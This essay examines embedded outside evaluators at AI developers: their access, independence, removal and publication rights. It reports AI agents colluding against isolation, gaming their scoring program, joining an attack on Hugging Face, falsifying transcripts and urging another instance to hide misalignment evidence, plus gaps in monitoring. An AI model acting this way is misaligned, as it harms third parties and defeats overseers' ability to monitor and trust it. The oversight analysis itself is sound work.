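By mid-2026, remote evaluators already saw more than the public did. In June, the independent evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

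METR had gone further for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used those models internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

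The four companies also filled in a detailed questionnaire about their models, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. A questionnaire can show what a company believes about its monitoring, but someone still has to test whether the monitoring works.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator played the attacker and looked for ways an agent's harmful behaviour could go undetected. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems.

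The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described some of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One bug had left some agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

This visit is the best evidence so far that an outsider on site can find things the company has missed. Anthropic had a strong incentive to find these weaknesses itself, yet one visitor found them in three weeks. But nobody gave a remote evaluator the same information for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the result came from being on site rather than from knowing the system. The visit covered only part of one safeguard, and Anthropic made no firm commitment to another visit. METR's public account doesn't describe what its evaluator could have done if Anthropic had declined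 to fix the problems.

### Six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran tests in which tens of thousands of AI agents tried to exploit flaws in target software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

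The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An auditor who saw only what OpenAI's monitors flagged would probably have missed the attack too.

OpenAI then invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but they returned twice in August, for a total of six days. On the second visit they ran more experiments and asked how OpenAI had put the data together. On the third, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier one.

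One term kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators first took it for a stage in a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had helped to organise many of the others. If they had ended their investigation after two days, as planned, they might have misread who was coordinating the work.

The three investigators worked mainly from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI supplied both. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the internal model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

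OpenAI also set the scope, choosing the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to fix. They could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI had responded well.

The records weren't entirely reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A company can hand over all its logs in good faith and still mislead an auditor. Direct access to the underlying systems would let auditors check the logs against them.

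METR's staff knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but one would expect this kind of pressure when investigators need a developer's consent for their next visit.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei made his pledge on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His plan included embedded evaluators, and Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, draws attention to his reason for including them. Anthropic's published safety documents already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include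 and omit".

Besides desks and badges, he promised evaluators company laptops and "ongoing access", which Nolan described as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators' tools, permissions and contact with employees would be broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. An outsider with all of this could follow up a suspicion without first explaining it to the company, at least within the systems those staff use.

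The same day, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft later said they generally supported the idea.

Ten days after his pledge, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessors published them. Such a delay makes sense for security. But by listing what outsiders should test, OpenAI is already making some of the choices that Amodei worried about.

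On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the speed-up as significant. The finding raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation. Nobody could measure such a speed-up by testing a released model, because it depends on how the company's staff use AI and what they get done with it.

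### What OpenAI's auditors get

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). Transluce had set out its own terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Host | Auditors | Length | What they examine | Main limits on access |
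|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, one person | Three weeks, March 2026 | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | One safeguard; no firm commitment to a second visit |
| OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, three people | Six days, July and August 2026 | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI set the scope and supplied the data |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people | Four months, announced in November 2026 | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Selected models and checkpoints; a list of approved employees |
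| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments, announced in November 2026 | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then monitoring | One run in the first phase; only a preliminary agreement on the second |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Announced in November 2026 | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

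These terms go well beyond what a remote tester normally gets. METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, records of what the model did in training, and records of what the monitors caught. According to the announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed.

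Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with unedited reasoning, a large number of transcripts from past training and tests, and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. They may also run some of their own tests. Apollo Research's first stage covers training, and OpenAI has promised relevant training data, records of changes to the training, behaviour that its monitors flagged, and conversations with researchers who can explain them.

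Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They will publish some findings, but they work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is less help to outsiders who want to check whether OpenAI's claims are true.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The clearest gap is in whom auditors can talk to. Apollo Research's staff may talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive.

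Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thinks auditors need these conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots".

An approved list could be particularly awkward for an employee with a concern. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued in October that OpenAI's latest firings showed the risks of self-policing. Whatever the reasons for those firings, an employee who shares that view may not approach an auditor who has to tell OpenAI about the conversation. The auditor will then hear mostly from people the company was happy to put forward.

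OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learned informally. She said there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

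She has a point, since nobody has run a long embedded assessment at an AI developer before, and a narrow start lets both sides find out what goes wrong. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to follow the pilot with a broader one in early 2027. But OpenAI did have some guidance, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. Transluce will also use the forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions of its work. Altman had set a standard too when he compared evaluators to employees.

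Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and, in his view, nobody forced OpenAI to host them. He also notes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He thinks the company may be backing away from that pledge, though he hopes he is wrong.

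Refusals may matter more than the opening list. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this should make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing, although it won't give the auditors the missing evidence.

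### What auditors would need to see

Charnock and colleagues use "employee-like access" to mean the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, depending on the assessment. This doesn't mean access to everything, since an evaluator checking how AI agents are monitored, for example, doesn't need sales forecasts.

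Evaluators also need to test live systems. A monitor may look sound on paper and still fail when agents use a new tool or when another system passes it incomplete data. An end-to-end test would show whether harmful behaviour triggers an alert, whether the alert reaches a person, and whether that person acts in time. Such tests could set off false alarms or interrupt real work. Developers could label the evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the false alarms, but they would have to plan this with the evaluators beforehand.

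To assess a model's alignment, auditors need to examine its training as well as the finished model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, which in 2% of cases early in one stage of training, and in more than 20% later, mentioned that it might be in a test. An evaluator with access to several checkpoints, or saved versions of the model from during training, could see this change. Some warning signs can also disappear before release if a model learns to stop writing down reasoning that would reveal a problem.

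The developer's own tests may miss serious problems too. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. In Transluce's pilot, staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and attempts to game a task's scoring. They would learn less from the test results alone.

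Auditors could see some of this without working inside the developer. Developers can provide checkpoints remotely, much as they provide finished models, and evaluators can test them while training continues. A small random sample of training tasks also reveals less than the full collection, since competitors would mainly want the data in bulk. Cost alone would therefore not justify refusing such access.

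Conversations with staff are harder to replace. The people who run a safety system know which alerts their colleagues tend to ignore and which procedures nobody follows, and they may never have written this down. Charnock and colleagues admit that employees might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere if evaluators are in their meetings and internal chat. Internal chat also mixes safety discussions with personal information and company strategy, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to give evaluators access to all of Slack. It could still open the channels where staff discuss the systems under review.

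Documents help evaluators check what people tell them. Incident logs can show whether staff responded to an alert as quickly as they remember, and records of the developer's own tests can reveal that a reassuring result came from a weak attack. Staff can also explain what documents leave out. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had to ask OpenAI's staff how the company had constructed the data. Each source of evidence has gaps, and Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to need all three.

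The need for several sources becomes clearer with a specific claim. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation lists four things that a developer must be able to say with confidence:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so;
- it never attempted subversion while the company used it internally;
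- the company would notice if it reasoned about subversion.

OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research will assess versions of all four. The claim about internal use may be the hardest to confirm, because a single counterexample would disprove it. A sample of transcripts with no counterexamples would be weak evidence if the evaluator didn't know how the company had chosen the sample or what it had failed to record. Even in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI was trying to supply a fuller set, the data omitted a small fraction of the agents' activity. To know how complete the records are, an evaluator therefore needs to see the systems that produce them.

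Nobody can list in advance every document an auditor will need, so it matters how the company handles new requests. At OpenAI, Transluce has to get permission each time. Charnock and colleagues propose access by default. Under that rule, the company could still protect a valuable training method, but it would have to explain why the method needed protection from an evaluator working on a company laptop inside its offices.

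Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. Resources could become a serious limit. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI, too few to look closely at everything the company does with its models. A larger team wouldn't guarantee a better result, since about 65 examiners at JPMorgan missed the London Whale trades.

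### How long auditors would need to stay

An assessment with a fixed end date is easier to plan and for a developer to accept, but it can end just as the evaluators start to understand the system. METR and Redwood Research avoided this at OpenAI only because the company invited them back. An agreement could instead let evaluators stay until they have answered the agreed questions, up to a maximum length of time.

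Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, which would keep findings current. It would also let evaluators check whether a repair still works months later, and they would already have passes and legal agreements when an incident occurs.

Timing also affects what auditors find. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may invite them mostly when it expects a good result. Visits every three months would prevent that, but staff could prepare for them. Developers could also agree to call evaluators in after certain events, such as a failed safeguard or a big jump in a model's abilities. But often only the developer would know that such an event had happened, and even it might not notice right away. In July, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind an attack.

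Unannounced visits would reveal more, but they are hard to arrange when each visitor needs vetting, a laptop and a supervisor. Evaluators who already work in the building would largely avoid this problem.

A long stay ties up people at the few organisations that can do this work, and it raises the risk of capture. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer should regularly review the findings.

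### An auditor's view and an attaché's view

An embedded auditor at OpenAI sees more of the host's internal work than an attaché normally does. Reading the unedited reasoning of an unreleased model is a little like reading the general staff's notes on one military exercise. An attaché would welcome that access but would also want to know who chose the exercise, and an auditor has the same reason to ask who chose the material under review.

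The attaché has more freedom in other respects, because a diplomat may go anywhere the host has not closed, while OpenAI's auditors have access only to what the company has agreed to open. The default access that Charnock and colleagues propose would give auditors something closer to a diplomat's freedom within the scope of their assessment.

Attachés are also freer than evaluators to choose whom they talk to. An attaché can have dinner with any willing officer and ask why half the aircraft did not fly, without the defence ministry's permission. The host country's police may watch the dinner, and the officer may get into trouble for it, but the attaché doesn't have to report the officer. An Apollo Research evaluator who got into a similar conversation with an engineer outside the approved list would have to involve OpenAI before continuing it.

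An attaché also has time to learn what is normal. Someone who has watched the host's army for three years may notice that a familiar unit is missing from a parade. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, and much of what they see will be new to them. METR has worked with OpenAI several times, which gives it an advantage, but its staff have spent only a few days at a time in the building.

Finally, attachés can check what the host shows them against newspapers, other contacts and what they see from the road. Auditors have fewer such checks because much of a developer's work leaves no trace outside the company. The Hugging Face attack was an exception because the victim kept its own records. Its forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's records to examine.

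## Who should choose, pay and remove an embedded auditor?

An attaché's home government pays them and decides on their promotion, discipline and recall. Evaluation organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do much the same for their own staff, so individual auditors already have something like an attaché's protection from the host. Unlike an army, however, these organisations depend on their hosts for embedded work. Developers decide which organisations to invite, and one that the leading developers stopped inviting would have no such work left.

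### What the current agreements say

OpenAI must review and approve each member of Transluce's embedded team before the six-week pilot begins. It can screen them for security and confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest.

Those checks are reasonable for people who will work with an unreleased model. On paper they are also narrower than a receiving state's power under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, since a state needs no grounds to reject a proposed defence attaché. But OpenAI also chose Transluce itself, and a receiving state has no equivalent power. If Russia rejects the officers Britain proposes, it cannot choose another country to report to Britain instead.

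OpenAI also has little reason to look for conflicts of interest that favour it. It will want to know if a candidate has a job offer from Anthropic. But a candidate who hopes to work for OpenAI has a conflict too, and someone other than the host has to look for it.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of compute and provides devices and a temporary workspace. This help is hard to avoid when the work involves internal models on OpenAI's own systems, and Transluce can't spend free compute on salaries. But paying for the compute lets OpenAI influence how many experiments the auditors can run. Agreeing on a compute budget before the work starts would remove much of that influence.

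An auditor that charges the developer no fee needs someone else to pay its staff. Transluce, a non-profit, can work this way for six weeks, but permanent teams at every frontier developer would be much harder to fund with donations.

OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

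Six METR researchers now have desks at Anthropic. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the company compares this to the resident examiners at the largest banks. The comparison fits where the researchers work better than how they are appointed. Bank examiners work for an agency that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation.

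*Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also picked the consultancy Accenture, whose AI specialists will monitor Anthropic's development practices. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But it earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so it could have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading supplier, which a ban on holding equity would not remove.

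### Ties between auditors and developers

Shares and fees are fairly easy to prohibit, but other ties are harder. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. A rule on conflicts would have to cover takeovers as well as jobs, because an ordinary cooling-off period for individual auditors would not stop the host from buying the whole firm.

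Apollo Research has a different kind of tie, having previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training designed to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. That experience should help its staff start quickly on the present pilot. But they may be judging training methods close to ones they helped OpenAI test, and people tend to be more lenient about work they contributed to.

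An auditor who might later want a job at the host company also has a reason not to make enemies there. One METR researcher left after about 1.7 years to join a new team at OpenAI, expecting to be better placed there to study whether AI is about to start improving itself. There was nothing improper in the move, but it shows that an auditor's next job may be with the host. An American air force attaché, by contrast, usually expects the next job to be at home.

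Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want cooling-off periods both for auditors who join developers and for developers' staff who become auditors. Both periods make sense, but they have serious drawbacks in such a small field. Under a strict rule, a researcher who left OpenAI to become an auditor could not assess OpenAI for a while, and Anthropic might not want a rival's recent employee reading its code. The new auditor would then have little to do, because there are so few other frontier developers.

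A long ban on auditors later joining a developer could also put off good recruits. An accrediting body, which would appoint auditors and be responsible for them, could reduce this problem by paying former auditors while the ban lasts. A one-year ban, like the one for senior bank examiners, would be a modest start, but it should also cover the host's competitors, because a job with one would be just as tempting and the host would worry about what information the auditor took there.

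All of these rules depend on having enough qualified people. Leicht writes that the field is "not quite an ecosystem yet". He considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research moving towards that and a few others working on narrower problems. He doesn't want the government or AI safety researchers to rely on one organisation never making a mistake.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit a role it does not understand. Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI could hardly meet that standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary expertise could subcontract or form consortia. This would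 help fill gaps in their skills but would not increase the total number of skilled people.

Scarcity gives the best-known auditors some protection. If a developer dismissed METR, it would struggle to find a replacement that outsiders trusted as much. A new organisation with no reputation lacks this protection and may be keener to please its first client.

Even an auditor with no financial ties can become too friendly with the host. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo says that auditors primarily need access to people, so keeping them away from staff would defeat the purpose. An outside employer can at least limit how long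 they stay and make their careers depend on colleagues elsewhere.

### What happens when a developer wants an auditor out

When an attaché is expelled under Article 9, the post remains, and the sending state can propose a successor and publicise the case. A company that ends its contract with an evaluation organisation may remove the post along with the auditor. It may only need to let a six-week agreement expire.

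Transluce's announcement covers the approval of staff but not their removal. If OpenAI asked one of them to leave, the procedure for disputes over access and "other conditions" would presumably apply. Transluce could then complain to someone outside OpenAI's management, but the procedure does not entitle Transluce to send a replacement.

The public would probably hear about a removal only from the auditors. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and that right ought to cover the loss of a team member. Without such a right, a confidentiality agreement might prevent an organisation from explaining why its report had stopped halfway.

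A developer can also leave the auditors in place but reduce what they may do. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. The limits might leave Apollo Research unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. A rule on removal would therefore be easy to evade unless it also covered large cuts in access.

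When an American listed company changes its financial auditor, it must publicly report the change within four business days, state whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The departing auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could adopt a similar practice for embedded auditors without revealing anything about a model.

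### Who else could appoint the auditors

The developer need not be the one who chooses. Most proposals fall into one of these groups:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer invites an evaluator | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders | The developer |
| Licensed private verifiers compete for business | The developer, from among licensed organisations | The developer | The developer, by changing verifier, or the government, by revoking the licence |
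| A public body assigns private auditors | The public body | The public body, perhaps from a levy on developers | The public body |
| The government employs inspectors | A government agency | The agency, perhaps from fees | The agency |
| Developers must buy liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer |

Letting the developer invite the auditor is the only arrangement that needs no new institution. It also works reasonably well when the developer wants to find its own mistakes, as it did during METR's three weeks at Anthropic. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early models since GPT-4 and describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing, in which teams apply their own methods. A developer that wants to reassure the public also has an incentive to pick a respected auditor, since praise from an unknown one would do little to reassure people,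 but this incentive is weakest when the developer has something to hide.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers reach it. Developers must pay for this oversight, and the licensed organisations compete for their business. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, favours a version he calls "private governance". The non-profit Fathom has turned that version into model legislation.

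Several American bills would create private AI verifiers. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), supporters think that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that a safety rule fixed in advance may soon be out of date. Supporters also argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should push them to develop better methods.

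The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Suppose one verifier wants another month of tests before certifying a model and its competitor does not. The developer has an obvious reason to hire the competitor next time, and the stricter verifier can see that its standards lose it business. Competition may improve the tests, but it may also reward verifiers for requiring fewer of them, so standards could fall without anyone taking a bribe.

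The best reply is that a licence is worth more to a verifier than any one client. A verifier that certified a dangerous developer could lose its licence, and with it all its business, so it should be reluctant to do a client favours. This only works if the government stays involved and is willing to revoke licences. Financial auditing works similarly, with companies choosing and paying their auditors under a regulator's supervision.

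But the threat only works if someone discovers the weak checks. A bad financial audit may eventually come to light when a company's accounts don't match its cash, whereas a weak check on an AI model might go unnoticed for years, or until a serious accident. To catch weak checks, the licensing authority would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, which takes expertise that supporters of the system say governments lack. LawAI therefore has the stronger argument unless the licences come with well-informed oversight.

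The essay's remedy is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, so it would have a direct reason to investigate properly. It could refuse cover or charge more until the developer fixed a problem. This is attractive for ordinary harms, for which an insurer can expect to pay claims, but less convincing for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, since it can't lose more than it has. Brundage and colleagues also urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover them.

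Leicht wants the government to back third-party evaluators and secure their access without employing them. He thinks American agencies lack the necessary talent and that departments are fighting over who controls AI policy. Expertise in one department could go unused if another department won, whereas private evaluators could work for whichever one did. He also considers embedding too intrusive for the government to do directly, and compares it with the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing officials inside companies.

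He calls capture an unsolved problem in the long run, but he expects a government mandate to help, because evaluators could be more adversarial if their hosts no longer decided whether to have them. Someone in government would then have to oversee the evaluators, so his plan reduces the need for expertise in government but doesn't remove it. The plan also depends on the administration in office, which could ignore a warning or use the auditors against a company it disliked.

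Government inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, would have the clearest equivalent of an attaché's commission, but they would be hard to recruit. An agency would have to compete with developers and evaluation organisations for the same small group of people, probably while offering lower pay. Engineers might also be less candid with its staff.

Assigning private auditors through a public body seems the best compromise for now. It can use the people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce without letting the company they assess choose among them. The body would still need to know enough to assign the right team, but picking a competent auditor is easier than assessing a frontier model. If only one suitable team exists, the power to assign auditors makes very little difference.

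### Who checks the auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. If other evaluators documented their conditions against it, as Transluce has, readers could compare audits and notice when one team had much less freedom than another.

The independence test in the forum's open letter would probably cause problems for some current arrangements. It could exclude a consultancy that gets enough business from a developer, and it would exclude Goodfire if OpenAI bought it. But the standard is voluntary, so it relies on evaluators to apply it to themselves and on developers to accept the result. An organisation desperate for access might agree to poor conditions and document them well.

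Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to deal with this. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would write standards, with the government giving final approval, and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues hope that a non-profit could adapt as quickly as the private sector and get its authority from the government's approval.

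The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, which would suit a field where one team understands training and another information security. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an auditor who accepted weaker conditions. The paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

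The paper's many authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would themselves face the proposed oversight. This is mildly encouraging, although a listed author does not necessarily endorse every claim. Established organisations may also benefit from accreditation rules that newcomers find hard to meet. Because so few auditors are available, the overseer should avoid requirements that mostly reward size or paperwork.

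An overseer would need some access to confidential evidence, since it cannot judge an audit from the published summary alone. Developers will dislike showing their secrets to another organisation. The overseer could limit the risk of leaks by examining a random sample of audits in detail, on the developer's premises, without telling the auditors beforehand which ones.

### A rule for appointment and removal

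Embedded auditors could have something close to an attaché's security if an accrediting body took the place of the sending state:

- The accrediting body chooses the organisation and the people. It pays them from a common fund, and each developer's contribution stays the same whatever the auditors find.
- The developer sees each name in advance and has 20 days to object, the period that the INF Treaty allowed for factory inspectors. It has to give the body a reason, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest.
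- If the developer keeps refusing people, the overseer of auditors reviews the refusals, much as the IAEA's board can do with a state that rejects inspectors repeatedly.
- The developer can suspend an individual's access at once for security reasons. The rest of the team keeps working, and the body names a successor within a fixed time.
- The body publishes the fact of every removal or major cut in access, with the developer's general reason and any reply from the auditor.

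Requiring a developer to give reasons for removing an auditor departs from diplomatic practice, in which a state can expel an attaché at any time without explanation. States get that power in return for granting immunity. A developer can still sue an auditor, so it has a weaker claim to the same power. A state may also struggle to prove that an attaché was spying, but a developer that issues an auditor's laptop and badge can usually check which files the auditor opened and which rooms they entered.

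Even a quick replacement would disrupt the work. The successor has to learn the systems and win people's trust again, and a developer under investigation might accept some bad publicity in exchange for the delay. To prevent such delays, the accrediting body could make the final decision on any removal during an open investigation, much as a host cannot have chemical inspectors removed once it knows they are coming. The developer could suspend an auditor's access in an emergency, but it would have to restore that access if the body found no good reason for the suspension.

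## Who receives the auditor's findings, and who can hold them back?

A defence attaché reports in secret to one government, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars the host state from opening those reports. An AI auditor writes for the public, but the host developer reads the report first and can ask for cuts.

An attaché can write that a general is incompetent and name the officer who said so, because the host state should never see the report. The sending state decides what to do with it and usually publishes none of it. But an auditor's report also reaches the developer's competitors and anyone who wants to attack its systems. The developer therefore has a better reason to review a draft than a host state has to read an attaché's report, but it can also use the review to remove whatever embarrasses it.

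### From approving reports to requesting cuts

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would look for confidential details and not judge the evaluation's conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change the evaluation's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

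That right covered some of the most important material. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents. Without this material, readers would have had mostly capability scores, and METR did not consider its main measurement robust.

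METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental leaks, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An informal understanding depends on goodwill, which a developer is most likely to withdraw when a finding is damaging.

In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would not have editorial control, and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said both companies privately sought significant control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both still wanted strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

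Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but a new firm needs Anthropic's approval to publish a report until the firm knows the models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large.

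A new firm may well misread what it sees at Anthropic, so some checking makes sense. Anthropic could correct mistakes if it had a right to comment on the draft. A right to approve the draft would also let Anthropic require changes, and a firm with no reputation of its own is in the worst position to refuse them.

### What OpenAI can ask auditors to remove

The agreements OpenAI announced in November give auditors better terms than METR had in June. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable".

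Apollo Research might report that OpenAI's monitors missed a type of attack, without saying which type or how it found out. This is much better than silence, but readers would have to trust Apollo Research. A government can more easily trust its attaché, because it trained the attaché and can ask for the details in private.

The ban on cutting unfavourable findings is useful but may be hard to enforce. A damaging finding about an internal system will usually also contain confidential details, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality as its reason for cutting it.

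Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". "Non-public information" could cover almost everything an embedded auditor learns. Transluce's announcement contains no promise like the one Apollo Research obtained about unfavourable findings.

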